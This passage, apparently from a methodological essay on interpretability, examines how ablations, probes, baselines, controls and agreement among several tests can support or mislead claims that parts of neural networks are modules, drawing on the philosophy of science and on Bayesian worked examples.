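A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint, which removes the difference between the two statements. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of 2(3 − 0)/(2 − 4), or −3. This produces a "false" signal three times as strong as a real false statement does, rather than removing the neuron's signal.

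On the false statement, setting the neuron to zero acts as a signal of +3, which strengthens the correct signal. A researcher who tested only true statements could greatly overestimate the neuron's importance, and one who tested only false statements might conclude that the model does better without it. Setting the neuron to its average activation can also mislead. If three quarters of the statements in the data are true, the average is 3.5, which leaves half of the "true" signal in place.

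Ablation can also appear to help because of normalisation. Before a language model scores the possible next tokens, it divides the final hidden state by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the hidden state smaller, so the division amplifies whatever remains. For example, suppose the right token's score is 10, of which one head directly contributes 0.15. Removing the head leaves 9.85, but if the hidden state's size falls enough to amplify everything by 2%, the final score is 10.05, and the model seems slightly better without the head even though the head was helping.

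Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports this in a small model, Pythia-160M. They chose a head in the last layer, where only normalisation could respond to its removal, and found that replacing its output with zeros could raise the right token's score even when the head had been supporting that token. They estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair, their term for all such compensation. Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes more than offset the damage from removing a head. A null result averaged over many tokens can therefore hide harm on some and improvement on others.

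Ahmad and colleagues also question whether apparent backups are dormant. They varied the dose applied to the one or two most important neurons earlier in the model and measured how 81 neurons and other directions affected the verdict. In 68 cases, the contribution changed roughly in proportion to the dose. Of these, 52 were what they call counterweights, which pushed against the earlier signal even without an intervention. Weakening that signal also weakened their push, which looks like compensation.

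This resembles the change that McGrath and colleagues found in late feed-forward layers. Ahmad and colleagues present it as a general explanation of self-repair, but their evidence is narrower. They chose directions associated with words for truth and falsity, and tested the proportional relationship mainly within the normal range of activity. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed this relationship, and all seven were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated, although the tasks and models differed.

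In the intact model, removing a dormant backup should change nothing, while removing a counterweight should make the model more confident in the right answer. Both can hide the importance of S, but only a backup counts against the claim that S is the only part that does its job, because a counterweight can't do that job.

Researchers should check how much an ablation changed before blaming either. In OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues found that removing a single expert shifted the hidden state by an average of 0.0041 in the first layer and 0.1697 in the last, about 41 times as much. The small harm in the first layer may partly reflect how little the expert added. But Qwen1.5-MoE showed a similar increase without a similar concentration of harm in the last layer, so the size of the shift isn't the whole explanation.

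### How the definition decides what can fail

Researchers can define a module as a part of the network that passes all four tests, or as a part that passes at least one. One sound failure refutes a claim of modularity under the first definition, but refuting it under the second requires the part to fail all four tests. If the researcher hasn't fixed the part S in advance, every other part that could be the module must also fail all four, which nobody can check in a large model.

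Requiring all four makes the label "modular" informative. An engineer who hears that a device is modular expects its parts to have few connections between them, separate jobs and separate failures. If a network met the same standard, researchers could predict many things about it, for instance that they could study or replace one part without disturbing the others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count this as a virtue because we learn more from a correct explanation when it rules out more possibilities.

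But requiring a module to pass all four tests would exclude systems that many researchers want to call modular. The rotated subspaces in tanh networks would fail a structural test on neurons, even though removing them produced a double dissociation. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* defines modules by which inputs use them and deliberately leaves the weights unconstrained. Requiring all four would also reject some real modules by mistake. If each test detects a real module 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a real module passes all four only 41% of the time.

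The argument for requiring a candidate module to pass only one test is that nobody knows in advance whether a trained network will separate its tasks through wiring, routing or geometry. Requiring all of them could make researchers discard promising candidates. This rule is good for deciding what to investigate, but it is too weak as a definition, because networks that had memorised random labels passed the structural test although their task had no meaningful parts. If each of the four tests wrongly passes 10% of non-modules, again independently, 34% of non-modules will pass at least one.

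The weak definition also makes it easy to change the claim after a failure. A researcher whose part fails an ablation test can say that it was a representational module all along. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss a safeguard against this from the physicist David Deutsch, who argued that good explanations are hard to vary. They formalise it as

*hv*(*E*) = log P(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

where *k* measures the complexity of explanation *E*. An explanation is hard to vary if any small edit lowers this score. Replacing "S serves arithmetic" with "S serves arithmetic in some sense" fits more results, but only by predicting less about each one.

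It is simpler to name the property. "S is causally selective for arithmetic" depends on the results of ablations, and "S is structurally separate" depends on the wiring. Either claim can be true without the other, and "module" without a qualifier can remain a stronger term for parts with several of these properties.

All of these definitions still require a cutoff for each test. Treating modularity as a matter of degree avoids this, as with the results for Command A+. But "somewhat modular" describes almost every network, so a claim about degree needs a number before a test can refute it. For example, a test refutes the claim "Removing S reduces performance on task A at least three times as much as on task B" if the whole plausible range for the ratio lies below three. A range from two to five would not refute it.

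### Mayo's requirement of severity

Popper's asymmetry leaves open when passing a test supports a claim. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that it does so only if the test was severe, meaning that the claim would probably have failed the test if it were false. In the first section's ablation example, if 20 of the 100 random groups matched the gap for S, a group with no special role would have about a 20% chance of passing.

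A test can have a strict threshold and still be impossible to fail. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four thresholds before analysing a small language model trained to track nested brackets. One required a specification of the model to match the model's weights closely. McCann had built the specification from those weights, so the difference had to be zero.

Two other thresholds required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of changing components. The predictions came from integrated gradients, which adds up a component's effect along a path from its average value to its normal value. That total equals the effect of replacing the component with its average, so the predictions had to match the measurements apart from rounding. McCann acknowledges that passing these thresholds shows only that the calculations are consistent.

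The fourth threshold limited how far the model's outputs could differ from those of the correct algorithm. This test could fail, and it did, with an error 1.74 times the limit. When McCann applied the predictions to copies of the model trained from other random starting points, the correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69. This was a severe test because the copies could differ from the original.

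Severity also applies to failures. A failed test counts strongly against a claim only if the claim, were it true, would probably have passed. A test of 25 questions, or an ablation whose effect backup components can hide, may fail whether or not the part is a module.

### Untrained networks as baselines

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers studying neural networks need to check their methods by running their whole analysis on a network with random weights. The title refers to a similar check in neuroscience, a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. A standard analysis tested many brain regions without correcting for chance findings, and some of them seemed to respond.

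To do this for probes, the researchers used BERT, a language model, and 1,000 film reviews. For each layer, they trained a probe to tell from BERT's average activity whether a review was positive. They repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. If B is the number of random networks, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well)/(B + 1)

Even 20 random networks can give a *p*-value as low as 1/21, or 0.048, so the check need not be expensive.

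In the trained model, probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. A random network still passes on a lot of information about which words a review contains, and a probe can learn that "excellent" usually means a positive review. When the probes had to identify parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers beat probes on the random networks.

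These results show that a probe can find the information in the other layers without help from the network's training, not that those layers lack it. The baseline therefore allows a more severe test of the claim that a network has learned to separate two kinds of information, but it is irrelevant to whether the information is present.

What a randomised control shows also depends on which parts of the network are randomised. One study of Pythia-160m tested whether activity on place names predicted latitude and longitude. It kept the model's learned token embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the final layer, and trained layers did clearly better. This comparison isolates what the later layers add, whereas randomising the embeddings as well would have combined the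 two contributions.

Untrained networks are less useful as baselines for ablation, because ablation can't impair performance on a task the network never learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other baselines that could be used instead, including partly trained versions of the network and networks with only one block randomised.

### Controls that remove only the variable at issue

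An untrained network differs from a trained one in many ways. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues for controls that remove only the variable the claim is about and keep as much of the procedure as possible. Eftekharizadeh tested whether a language model's explanation of an answer uses the information that caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

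In one model, Eftekharizadeh found directions in the activity that encoded which option the expert had named, with an R² of 0.95. Changing the activity along these directions affected the model's predictions as it began to explain its answer. Random directions with similar geometry had a smaller effect, so a study with only that control would have reported success.

For a stricter control, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels for which option the expert had named, then found new directions by the same procedure. These directions couldn't encode the expert's choice, yet they reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore came from the procedure, not the information the directions were supposed to carry.

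A similar control could test a supposed module for arithmetic. Researchers would shuffle the labels "arithmetic" and "grammar" on the problems used to choose neurons, choose a second group of neurons by the same method, and remove it. If the method compares raw differences in activity, this group would tend to contain the outlier neurons that worried Hanna and colleagues, because those neurons show the largest differences by chance. It would therefore be a fairer comparison than a random group of neurons.

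Matching a control group to the tested group in one respect can make it a worse control in another. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested a group of 443 of the 1,024 attention heads in Pythia-2.8B. Removing the group destroyed 97.1% of the model's gain from seeing a block of random tokens a second time. The group was so large that a control with the same number of heads in each layer had to share 222 heads with it, and removing that control destroyed nearly as much of the gain, 90.5%. Removing an equally large group drawn only from the remaining heads destroyed 2.9%, but that group couldn't match the original layer by layer. The first control overlaps too much with the tested group, and the second may differ from it in more than function.

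Researchers who run several controls can be tempted to rely on the one that gives the best result. To prevent this, Eftekharizadeh fixed the criteria before examining the test data. One criterion was that the ratio of the control's effect to the original effect had to have a 95% interval entirely below 0.5. Eftekharizadeh also used different questions to develop the method, choose the layer and run the final test, and did not allow a method that failed the final test to be replaced.

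Fixing a threshold in advance prevents researchers from moving it, but it doesn't make the test severe, as McCann's first three thresholds show. Researchers also still have to judge how to interpret a pass. A fourth model met all of Eftekharizadeh's criteria on one measure, but the original and control interventions had changed its activity by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh reported both facts and didn't change the criteria.

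A failed control does not by itself refute a claim. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments did "not establish" that the explanations use the expert's choice, because the model might use that choice through directions or layers that the interventions missed. To refute a claim about a specific part, researchers need an estimate precise enough to show that the part's effect is smaller than the claim requires.

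### Networks trained to have modules

Positive controls can show how often a test misses a real module. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* provides several suitable networks. Its method divides a layer of an image classifier into groups of neurons and, for each image, keeps only the most active group and sets the rest to zero. Training also rewards clear choices between groups and the use of all the groups. Training doesn't specify which kinds of image should share a group, but classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, used the same group about three times as often as expected by chance.

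A second version used the same rewards but kept every group active during training. Its groups also came to prefer different classes, but they depended on one another and worked poorly when the network could use only one at a time. This network would therefore pass a functional test but fail a test of whether a part can work alone. The networks with clustered weights described in the first section would pass a structural test, although their groups had no clear roles. A method that gives the same result for all three networks can't distinguish the properties it is meant to measure.

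*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025) trains a language model with separate experts for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge, so it provides a control closer to the work on large language models. If Han and colleagues' method were applied to this model and did not locate most of the neurons important for arithmetic in the logic expert, its results in ordinary models would be less convincing.

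Modules that designers build in are probably easier to detect than modules that emerge on their own during training, so finding built-in modules shows only that a test can detect modules at least that distinct. Researchers could train a series of networks with progressively weaker separation between modules and record where each test begins to fail. A negative result in an ordinary network would then rule out modules separated more strongly than the level at which the test fails.

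## When agreement among tests supports a conclusion

A part that isn't a module can pass even a severe test by luck or because the test has an unnoticed flaw. Researchers can guard against this by testing the same claim in several ways. If the tests have different weaknesses, the same error is unlikely to affect them all, so their agreement is better evidence than a single result.

Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, call this strategy triangulation. They take their definition from the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske (1959), who wrote about measuring the same property by several methods. The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981) argued that similar reasoning underlies many kinds of robustness, where a result stays the same when the method used to reach it changes.

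The standard example is the physicist Jean Perrin's argument that molecules exist. Stegenga (2009) recounts in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* that experiments on Brownian motion, X-ray diffraction, electrochemistry and other phenomena gave consistent values for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance. This agreement would be a remarkable coincidence if molecules didn't exist.

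### Four tests with independent errors

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that part S of a network is a module for arithmetic. Four tests are available, and each passes 80% of real modules but also 30% of parts that aren't modules. If S passes one test, the chance rises to 40%:

P(module | pass) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.40

A pass multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. If the tests' errors are independent, each further pass does the same, and four passes raise the chance to about 93%.

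Independence has an exact meaning here. For two results E₁ and E₂ and a hypothesis H, it requires

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

and the same equation with H false. Once we know whether S is a module, its result on one test must tell us nothing more about its result on another. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, prove that if both equations hold and each result supports H by itself, the two together always support it more than either does alone.

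In the example, none of the four tests is very reliable, since almost a third of non-modules pass each one, but four independent passes are still strong evidence. So the philosopher Robert Hudson is wrong to object that if one method is reliable we don't need the others, and if none is, adding more bad methods gains nothing. A test adds nothing only if modules and non-modules pass it equally often. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply to Hudson in much the same way, arguing that support comes in degrees.

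Hudson also argues that if independence is what matters, we could triangulate by repeating a single method, which he finds absurd. Kuorikoski and Marchionni accept that we could, as long as the repetitions are independent. For instance, taking more random samples is a better way to estimate a population's average than varying the method. But repetition can't remove a flaw that affects every repetition. If a researcher retrains a network from ten random starting points and gets the same result each time, the result isn't an accident of one training run, but it could still be due to badly chosen problems that all ten networks had to solve.

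### Different methods with the same error

Stegenga and Menon contrast this probabilistic independence with ontic independence, which methods have if they rely on different materials, theories or assumptions. Many philosophers have assumed that ontic independence is enough to make agreement convincing.

It can be hard to tell whether methods have even this kind of independence. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists thought they had discovered a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. Fitz-James observed mesosomes with both electron and light microscopes, after preserving the bacteria in several ways. Most scientists later concluded that mesosomes were artefacts. The observations had relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples. Stegenga and Menon call this shared technique an inferential bottleneck, and use Wimsatt's term "pseudorobustness" for this kind of agreement.

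A bottleneck weakens an argument without making its conclusion false. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues presented six kinds of evidence, including chemical composition, molecular weight and ultraviolet absorption, that the substance that transforms one type of bacteria into another is DNA. Critics replied that all six analyses used the same purified substance, which might contain a little protein, and that the protein could be the real cause. The chemical tests of the time could miss up to 5% of protein, so the objection was sound, but Avery's conclusion was correct.

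Even methods with no bottleneck can mislead when we combine them. In an invented case from Stegenga and Menon, half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla, and the murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the suspects from La Jolla, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood. For the others, both figures are 40%. Either clue alone raises the chance that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the chance to 33%. The problem comes from how the two features occur together among the suspects, since the methods for analysing hair and blood have nothing important in common.

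Stegenga and Menon admit the example is contrived and don't claim such cases are common. Shared errors are a more realistic worry for neural networks. Recording neurons and removing them are very different procedures, but the outlier neurons that worried Hanna and colleagues could distort the results of both.

Whether two methods are independent also depends on the question. Kuorikoski and Marchionni compare fMRI, which images the brain by tracking oxygen in the blood, with MEG, which tracks the tiny currents that neurons produce. The two provide fairly independent evidence of which brain areas are active, but much less independent evidence of what an area does, because researchers interpret both with the same assumptions about where functions are located. Similarly, suppose every arithmetic problem in an experiment contains digits and no grammar problem does. A probe and an ablation may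 then give independent evidence that S helps with the arithmetic problems, but neither shows whether S does arithmetic or only recognises digits.

### A shared artefact

Suppose the four-test example has a 20% chance of such a flaw, an artefact that makes S pass all four tests whether or not it is a module. Each test's overall pass rates stay at 80% for modules and 30% for other parts if the rates without the artefact are 75% and 12.5% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3). Anyone who checked the tests one at a time would therefore find the same pass rates as before. The table gives the chance that S is a module after all four tests.

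| Tests passed | Independent errors | Possible shared artefact |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

When the tests may share an artefact, passing four is weaker evidence that S is a module than passing one. The chance that S is a module starts at 0.20 and is 0.40 after one pass, 0.43 after two, 0.40 after three and 0.36 after four. If S kept passing more tests with the same flaw, the chance would fall back towards 0.20.

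This happens because agreement is also evidence of the artefact. Four passes raise the chance of an artefact from 20% to about 80%. If there is an artefact, the tests would pass whether or not S is a module, so the chance that S is a module stays at 20%. If there is no artefact, that chance is over 99%. Averaging the two cases, weighted by 80% and 20%, gives about a 36% chance that S is a module.

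Three passes and a failure are much better evidence, giving a probability of 0.94 that S is a module. The artefact would have made S pass every test, so the failure rules it out. Without the artefact, a part that isn't a module would pass a given test only one time in eight, so the three passes are strong evidence.

This follows from the model and doesn't mean a failure generally supports the conclusion. If the artefact makes each pass likely but not certain, a failure no longer rules out the artefact. The next table again keeps the overall pass rates at 80% and 30%.

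| Chance that S passes each test if there is an artefact | Four passes | Three passes and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| 95% | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.55 | 0.52 |

In the last row, four passes are slightly better evidence than three passes and a failure. A researcher who argues that a mixed result is more convincing than a unanimous one therefore needs evidence of how the artefact behaves.

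Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann show in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that two positive results from one instrument can be better evidence than one positive result from each of two instruments. In their model, an instrument is either reliable or gives positive results at a fixed rate whether or not the hypothesis is true.

For example, suppose each instrument has a 10% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive result 20% of the time. If the hypothesis starts with a 20% probability, two positive results from the same instrument raise it to 49%, while one positive result from each of two separate instruments raises it only to 38%. An unreliable instrument would give two positive results only 4% of the time, so the repeated result suggests that the instrument is reliable. If each instrument instead has a 50% chance of being reliable, two instruments give slightly stronger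 support, raising the probability to 90%, compared with 87% for one instrument used twice.

Agreement made the researcher more suspicious of the four tests because the artefact always produces a pass. Agreement makes Bovens and Hartmann's instrument more credible, however, because an unreliable instrument of their kind rarely gives a positive result. Researchers therefore need to know which results a faulty test would tend to give before they interpret agreement.

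### Ruling out a rival explanation

In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach argues that accounts based on probabilistic independence miss the kind of diversity that matters. Tests are almost never fully independent when the hypothesis is false, because something else might explain their agreement. If S passes one test without being a module, the reason it passed may also help it pass the next. On his account, a new test is useful if it can rule out a rival explanation of the results so far.

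His example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. Suppose someone sees it in pollen from one plant and suspects that the shape of the grains causes it. Seeing the same motion in differently shaped pollen from another plant would rule that out, but it wouldn't rule out a vital force in all pollen or an effect of the liquid. To test for a vital force, the researcher should look at particles that were never alive, because testing more kinds of pollen wouldn't help.

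The same reasoning applies to S. Suppose it has passed three tests that share the possible artefact, so the chance that it is a module is 0.40. Passing a fourth test with the same flaw would lower this to 0.36. The researcher could instead write the sums in words and put digits into the grammar problems. If digits are the only suspected artefact, and 80% of modules and 30% of other parts still pass the new test, a pass raises the chance to 0.64 and a failure lowers it to 0.16. A failure counts against S being a module because the artefact could still explain the three earlier passes.

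Kuorikoski and Marchionni see Schupbach's account as compatible with theirs, because triangulation also eliminates rival explanations. When the errors of different methods are fully independent, no shared error can explain their agreement. But they think the two strategies have different uses. Changing one feature at a time helps researchers locate an error, while using methods with as little in common as possible also protects against errors that nobody has thought of. For example, a researcher who had never noticed the digits could not have designed a test to rule them out.

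Stegenga and Menon agree with Schupbach that independence alone doesn't justify the special confidence people often place in agreement. Independence guarantees that agreement adds some support, but it may add only a little. They also doubt that scientists can usually tell whether the equations for independence hold. Schupbach developed his account further in 2018, and Harris's *Robustness Reexamined* (2025) examines its limits when models, rather than experiments, agree.

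### Calibration and complementary evidence

Many researchers align different techniques for reasons other than checking one against another. *Aligning Multiple Research Techniques in Cognitive Neuroscience* (Bechtel, 2002) describes one such reason, calibration, in which researchers use an established technique to decide how to interpret a new one. For instance, they identified the human counterpart of MT, a motion-responsive area of the monkey brain, by looking for a region that was active in human brain scans under the conditions that excited single cells in the monkey's MT. Because they had used the match to identify the region, they couldn't also treat it as independent confirmation. Similarly, a match between attribution patching and ablation doesn't independently confirm a module, because attribution patching is designed to estimate the results of ablation.

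The other reason is to get complementary information. Lesions can show that an area is necessary for a task, but not what it contributes. Recordings from single cells give clues to what information an area processes, though only for the few areas and stimuli that researchers choose. Brain scans can reveal a whole network of active areas. In Bechtel's view, these techniques are most useful together because each provides information that the others can't. The four kinds of test for neural networks are often complementary in the same way. Suppose a probe finds the answer to a sum in S, and removing S ruins the network's arithmetic. Together, these results support a fuller account of S than either would alone, but each supports a different claim about S.

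A finding can also be easy to repeat and still lack support from other techniques. Bechtel's *The Epistemology of Evidence in Cognitive Neuroscience* discusses 1994 brain scans by Endel Tulving and colleagues. To study how people form memories, they scanned volunteers deciding whether a word referred to a living thing, then subtracted the activity recorded during an easier task, checking the word for the letter "a". The difference was mainly in the left prefrontal cortex. To study retrieval, they subtracted the activity for new sentences from the activity for sentences the volunteers had heard the day before. This time the right prefrontal cortex stood out. Tulving and colleagues proposed that the left side is more involved in forming memories of events and the right side in retrieving them.

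The pattern was clear and others could replicate it, but it depended on subtraction. Randy Buckner pointed out that retrieval had also activated areas on the left. The subtraction removed these areas because the new sentences activated them too. When other researchers used pictures or unfamiliar faces instead of words, they found activity on the right as people formed memories. There was also little evidence that damage to the prefrontal areas impaired either process. Bechtel concluded that it was too soon to say whether the finding was an artefact. Repeating the original experiment would not have settled the matter, because every repetition would have used the same subtraction.

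Han and colleagues' minimal pairs have the same weakness. Repeating their analysis in six models can't reveal neurons that the method misses in every model.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

In 2009 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned neuroscientists about circular analysis, by which they meant selecting data because they show an effect and then using the same data to measure that effect. Noise affects which data are selected, so the measured effect is too large and may not be real.

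Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, none of which tends to be more active on arithmetic than on grammar. A researcher measures each neuron's average activity on 50 problems of each kind. The two averages will differ slightly by chance, and the researcher keeps the 100 neurons with the largest differences in favour of arithmetic. On those same problems, the average difference for these neurons will be about 2.7 standard errors, which looks like strong evidence of specialisation, but on new problems it will be about zero.

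Circular analysis can also make several tests agree. If the researcher trains a probe on these 100 neurons and scores it on the same 100 problems, the probe will probably distinguish arithmetic from grammar very well. A geometric test may also show that the arithmetic problems lie close together. The functional test and both representational tests would then support the same conclusion, although all three measured the same noise.

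Using separate problems to choose and test the neurons solves this, but it doesn't remove errors that both sets of problems share. If all the arithmetic problems contain digits, a random split puts digits in both sets. The result will then replicate on the second set even if S is a module for reading digits rather than for doing arithmetic.

### One finding under several names

Researchers can also count one finding several times by describing it in different ways. *Circular analysis* usually refers to errors caused by noise, but the *eLife* article *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* extends the term to errors caused by ignoring existing knowledge. It describes studies that test a new idea against a weak null baseline that omits a known fact that would explain the result. The new idea nearly always passes, and researchers end up explaining the same aspect of the data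 twice.

Many studies report that brain networks are "small worlds", with many triangles of connected regions and shortcuts between distant ones. But networks made of connected modules are already small worlds, so a researcher who reports both modules and small-world structure may have described one pattern in two ways.

The article demonstrates the problem on a toy brain network, using an invented feature called a controllable core. The network scored 3.02 on this feature. Comparison networks that kept each region's number of connections but not the modules scored only 2.72 (95% interval 2.62 to 2.88), so the feature appeared to be a new finding. Comparison networks that also kept the modules scored 3.00 (2.87 to 3.12), so the known modules were enough to explain the feature.

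By the article's count, 56% of the network neuroscience studies it evaluated, from ten journals over five years, contained at least one such analysis. The article didn't assess how much the problem affected each study, and some of the analyses may have been minor, so the figure doesn't mean that 56% of the main conclusions were wrong. The count also depends on which facts belong in the baseline, and researchers could disagree about that.

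Studies of artificial networks are open to the same mistake. The n-cut and Q scores of one set of weights both summarize the same wiring, so if both suggest that it falls into groups, the second score adds little. A better baseline can also reveal redundancy. Filan and colleagues' shuffled copies keep the weights in each layer but don't preserve the total strength of each neuron's connections. If copies that preserved both had n-cuts as low as the trained network's, differences in neurons' total connection strength would be enough to explain its groups.

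### What the tests share in each case

We look for bottlenecks by asking what the tests have in common. The table shows what they share for one set of results from each of the seven cases.

| Case | Tests or results compared | Data | Units | Model | Task labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut's reading network | Damage at two sites | Same 40 words | Two different sets of connections | Same design and training | Same: concrete and abstract |
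| Groups in the wiring (Hod and colleagues) | Weights, lesions, feature visualisation | Weights, real images and generated images | Same groups of neurons | Same networks | Image classes, used only in the lesions |
| Recurrent networks (Saha and colleagues) | Reading a task's answers from a subspace, then ablating it | Different trials of the same tasks | Same subspaces | Same networks | Same tasks and correct answers |
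| Experts in OLMoE (Herbst and colleagues) | Checking labels, measuring direct contributions | Text snippets, then prompts written from the labels | Same experts | Same model | Same written labels |
| Command A+ (Salomone and colleagues) | Routing, loss and accuracy | Several sets of texts and problems | Same six families | Same model | Same six categories |
| Mamba-2 (Jiang and Zhang) | Removing two sets of heads | Same texts | Two sets with 13 heads in common | Same model | Same kinds of token |
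| Language and reasoning (Han and colleagues) | Overlap, clustering and ablation | Same minimal pairs | Same top-ranked neurons | Same six models | Same four domains |

Tests can have some things in common without their agreement becoming weaker evidence. If two tests examine different neurons, their agreement is weak evidence about either group, so tests of one claim about S should use the same units and the same model. The conclusion then applies only to that model. Stegenga and Menon also point out that a shared assumption does no harm if it is almost certainly true. Two microscopes may both depend on the theory of light, but nobody thinks that theory is likely to be wrong.

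Task labels are a more serious problem because every case uses some, and they are often doubtful. If "concrete" really means "has many features", or "physical reasoning" partly means "has two solved examples before the question", every test that relies on the label shares the mistake. Structural tests avoid this because they use only the weights, so their agreement with another test would be valuable, although they can't show what job a group does.

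Herbst and colleagues' prompts create a different bottleneck, because they came from the labels. If a label describes only a small part of what an expert does, the prompts will also cover only that part. The expert may then contribute strongly on every prompt even though the label poorly describes what it usually does.

Han and colleagues' tests agree most clearly, but they also have the most in common, so they shouldn't count as three independent results. Their conclusion may still be right, as Avery's was.

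### When tests disagree

The tests in Hod and colleagues' study had less in common, and their results conflicted. Feature visualisation suggested that many of the groups were modules, but lesions gave little sign that any group served particular classes of image. Stegenga thinks such conflict is normal in science, and that philosophers overestimate how common agreement is because they study famous successes in retrospect.

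He illustrates the problem with influenza. In 2009, scientists still disagreed about whether it spreads through the air over long distances or mainly by close contact. Clinicians favoured close contact, because outbreaks rarely had the scattered pattern of airborne diseases and staff seldom caught influenza unless they had cared closely for a patient. Other scientists pointed to mathematical models, and to a case in which one passenger on a grounded aeroplane infected many others. Having several kinds of evidence hadn't settled the question, and scientists had no agreed way to combine them.

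Stegenga separates inconsistency, where one method supports a claim and another supports its denial, from incongruity, where the results are in such different terms that they are hard to compare. Tests of modularity are often incongruous. For example, no formula converts an n-cut of 8.35, a probe accuracy of 90% and a loss of 0.4 nats into a common unit.

Some disagreements between tests disappear once we state the claims fully. For example, Saha and colleagues could decode the strength of a motion from a direction that their networks barely needed. These results don't conflict, because a direction can carry information that the network makes little use of.

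If two tests of the same claim disagree, one of them may be faulty. Researchers can check by running both on a network whose modules they already know. Kuorikoski and Marchionni describe a similar check of fMRI. Neuroscientists long doubted the method because they didn't fully understand its physical basis, but they became convinced when others stimulated a monkey's brain directly and the scans changed accordingly. A test that fails on a suitable control deserves less weight, whichever conclusion it supports.

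Tests can seem to agree because researchers look for faults only in the ones that give unwelcome answers. Historical work that Stegenga and Menon cite suggests that biologists did this with mesosomes, treating agreement among methods as evidence that mesosomes were real and blaming disagreement on differences in the experiments. Selective reporting has the same effect. In the earlier example, a part that isn't a module would pass three out of ten tests on average, and a paper that reported only those three would seem to show perfect agreement.

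Counting how many tests S passes doesn't solve the problem, because some tests provide stronger evidence than others. Suppose S again has a 20% chance of being a module. It passes three weak tests, each of which passes 55% of modules and 45% of other parts. It fails one strong test, which passes 95% of modules and only 5% of other parts. S has passed three of the four tests, but if their errors are independent, the chance that it is a module falls to about 2%. If the three weak tests also used the same data, they should count as fewer than three independent tests.

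Kuorikoski and Marchionni point out that giving every test one vote is still a way of weighting them. It assumes that the tests are equally informative, which researchers would have to defend like any other assumption. Kuorikoski and Marchionni think that researchers with no basis for choosing weights should suspend judgement until they find out what went wrong. Finding this out is often practical for a neural network, because researchers can rerun the tests on the same trained network, change one thing at a time and see which change makes the results agree.
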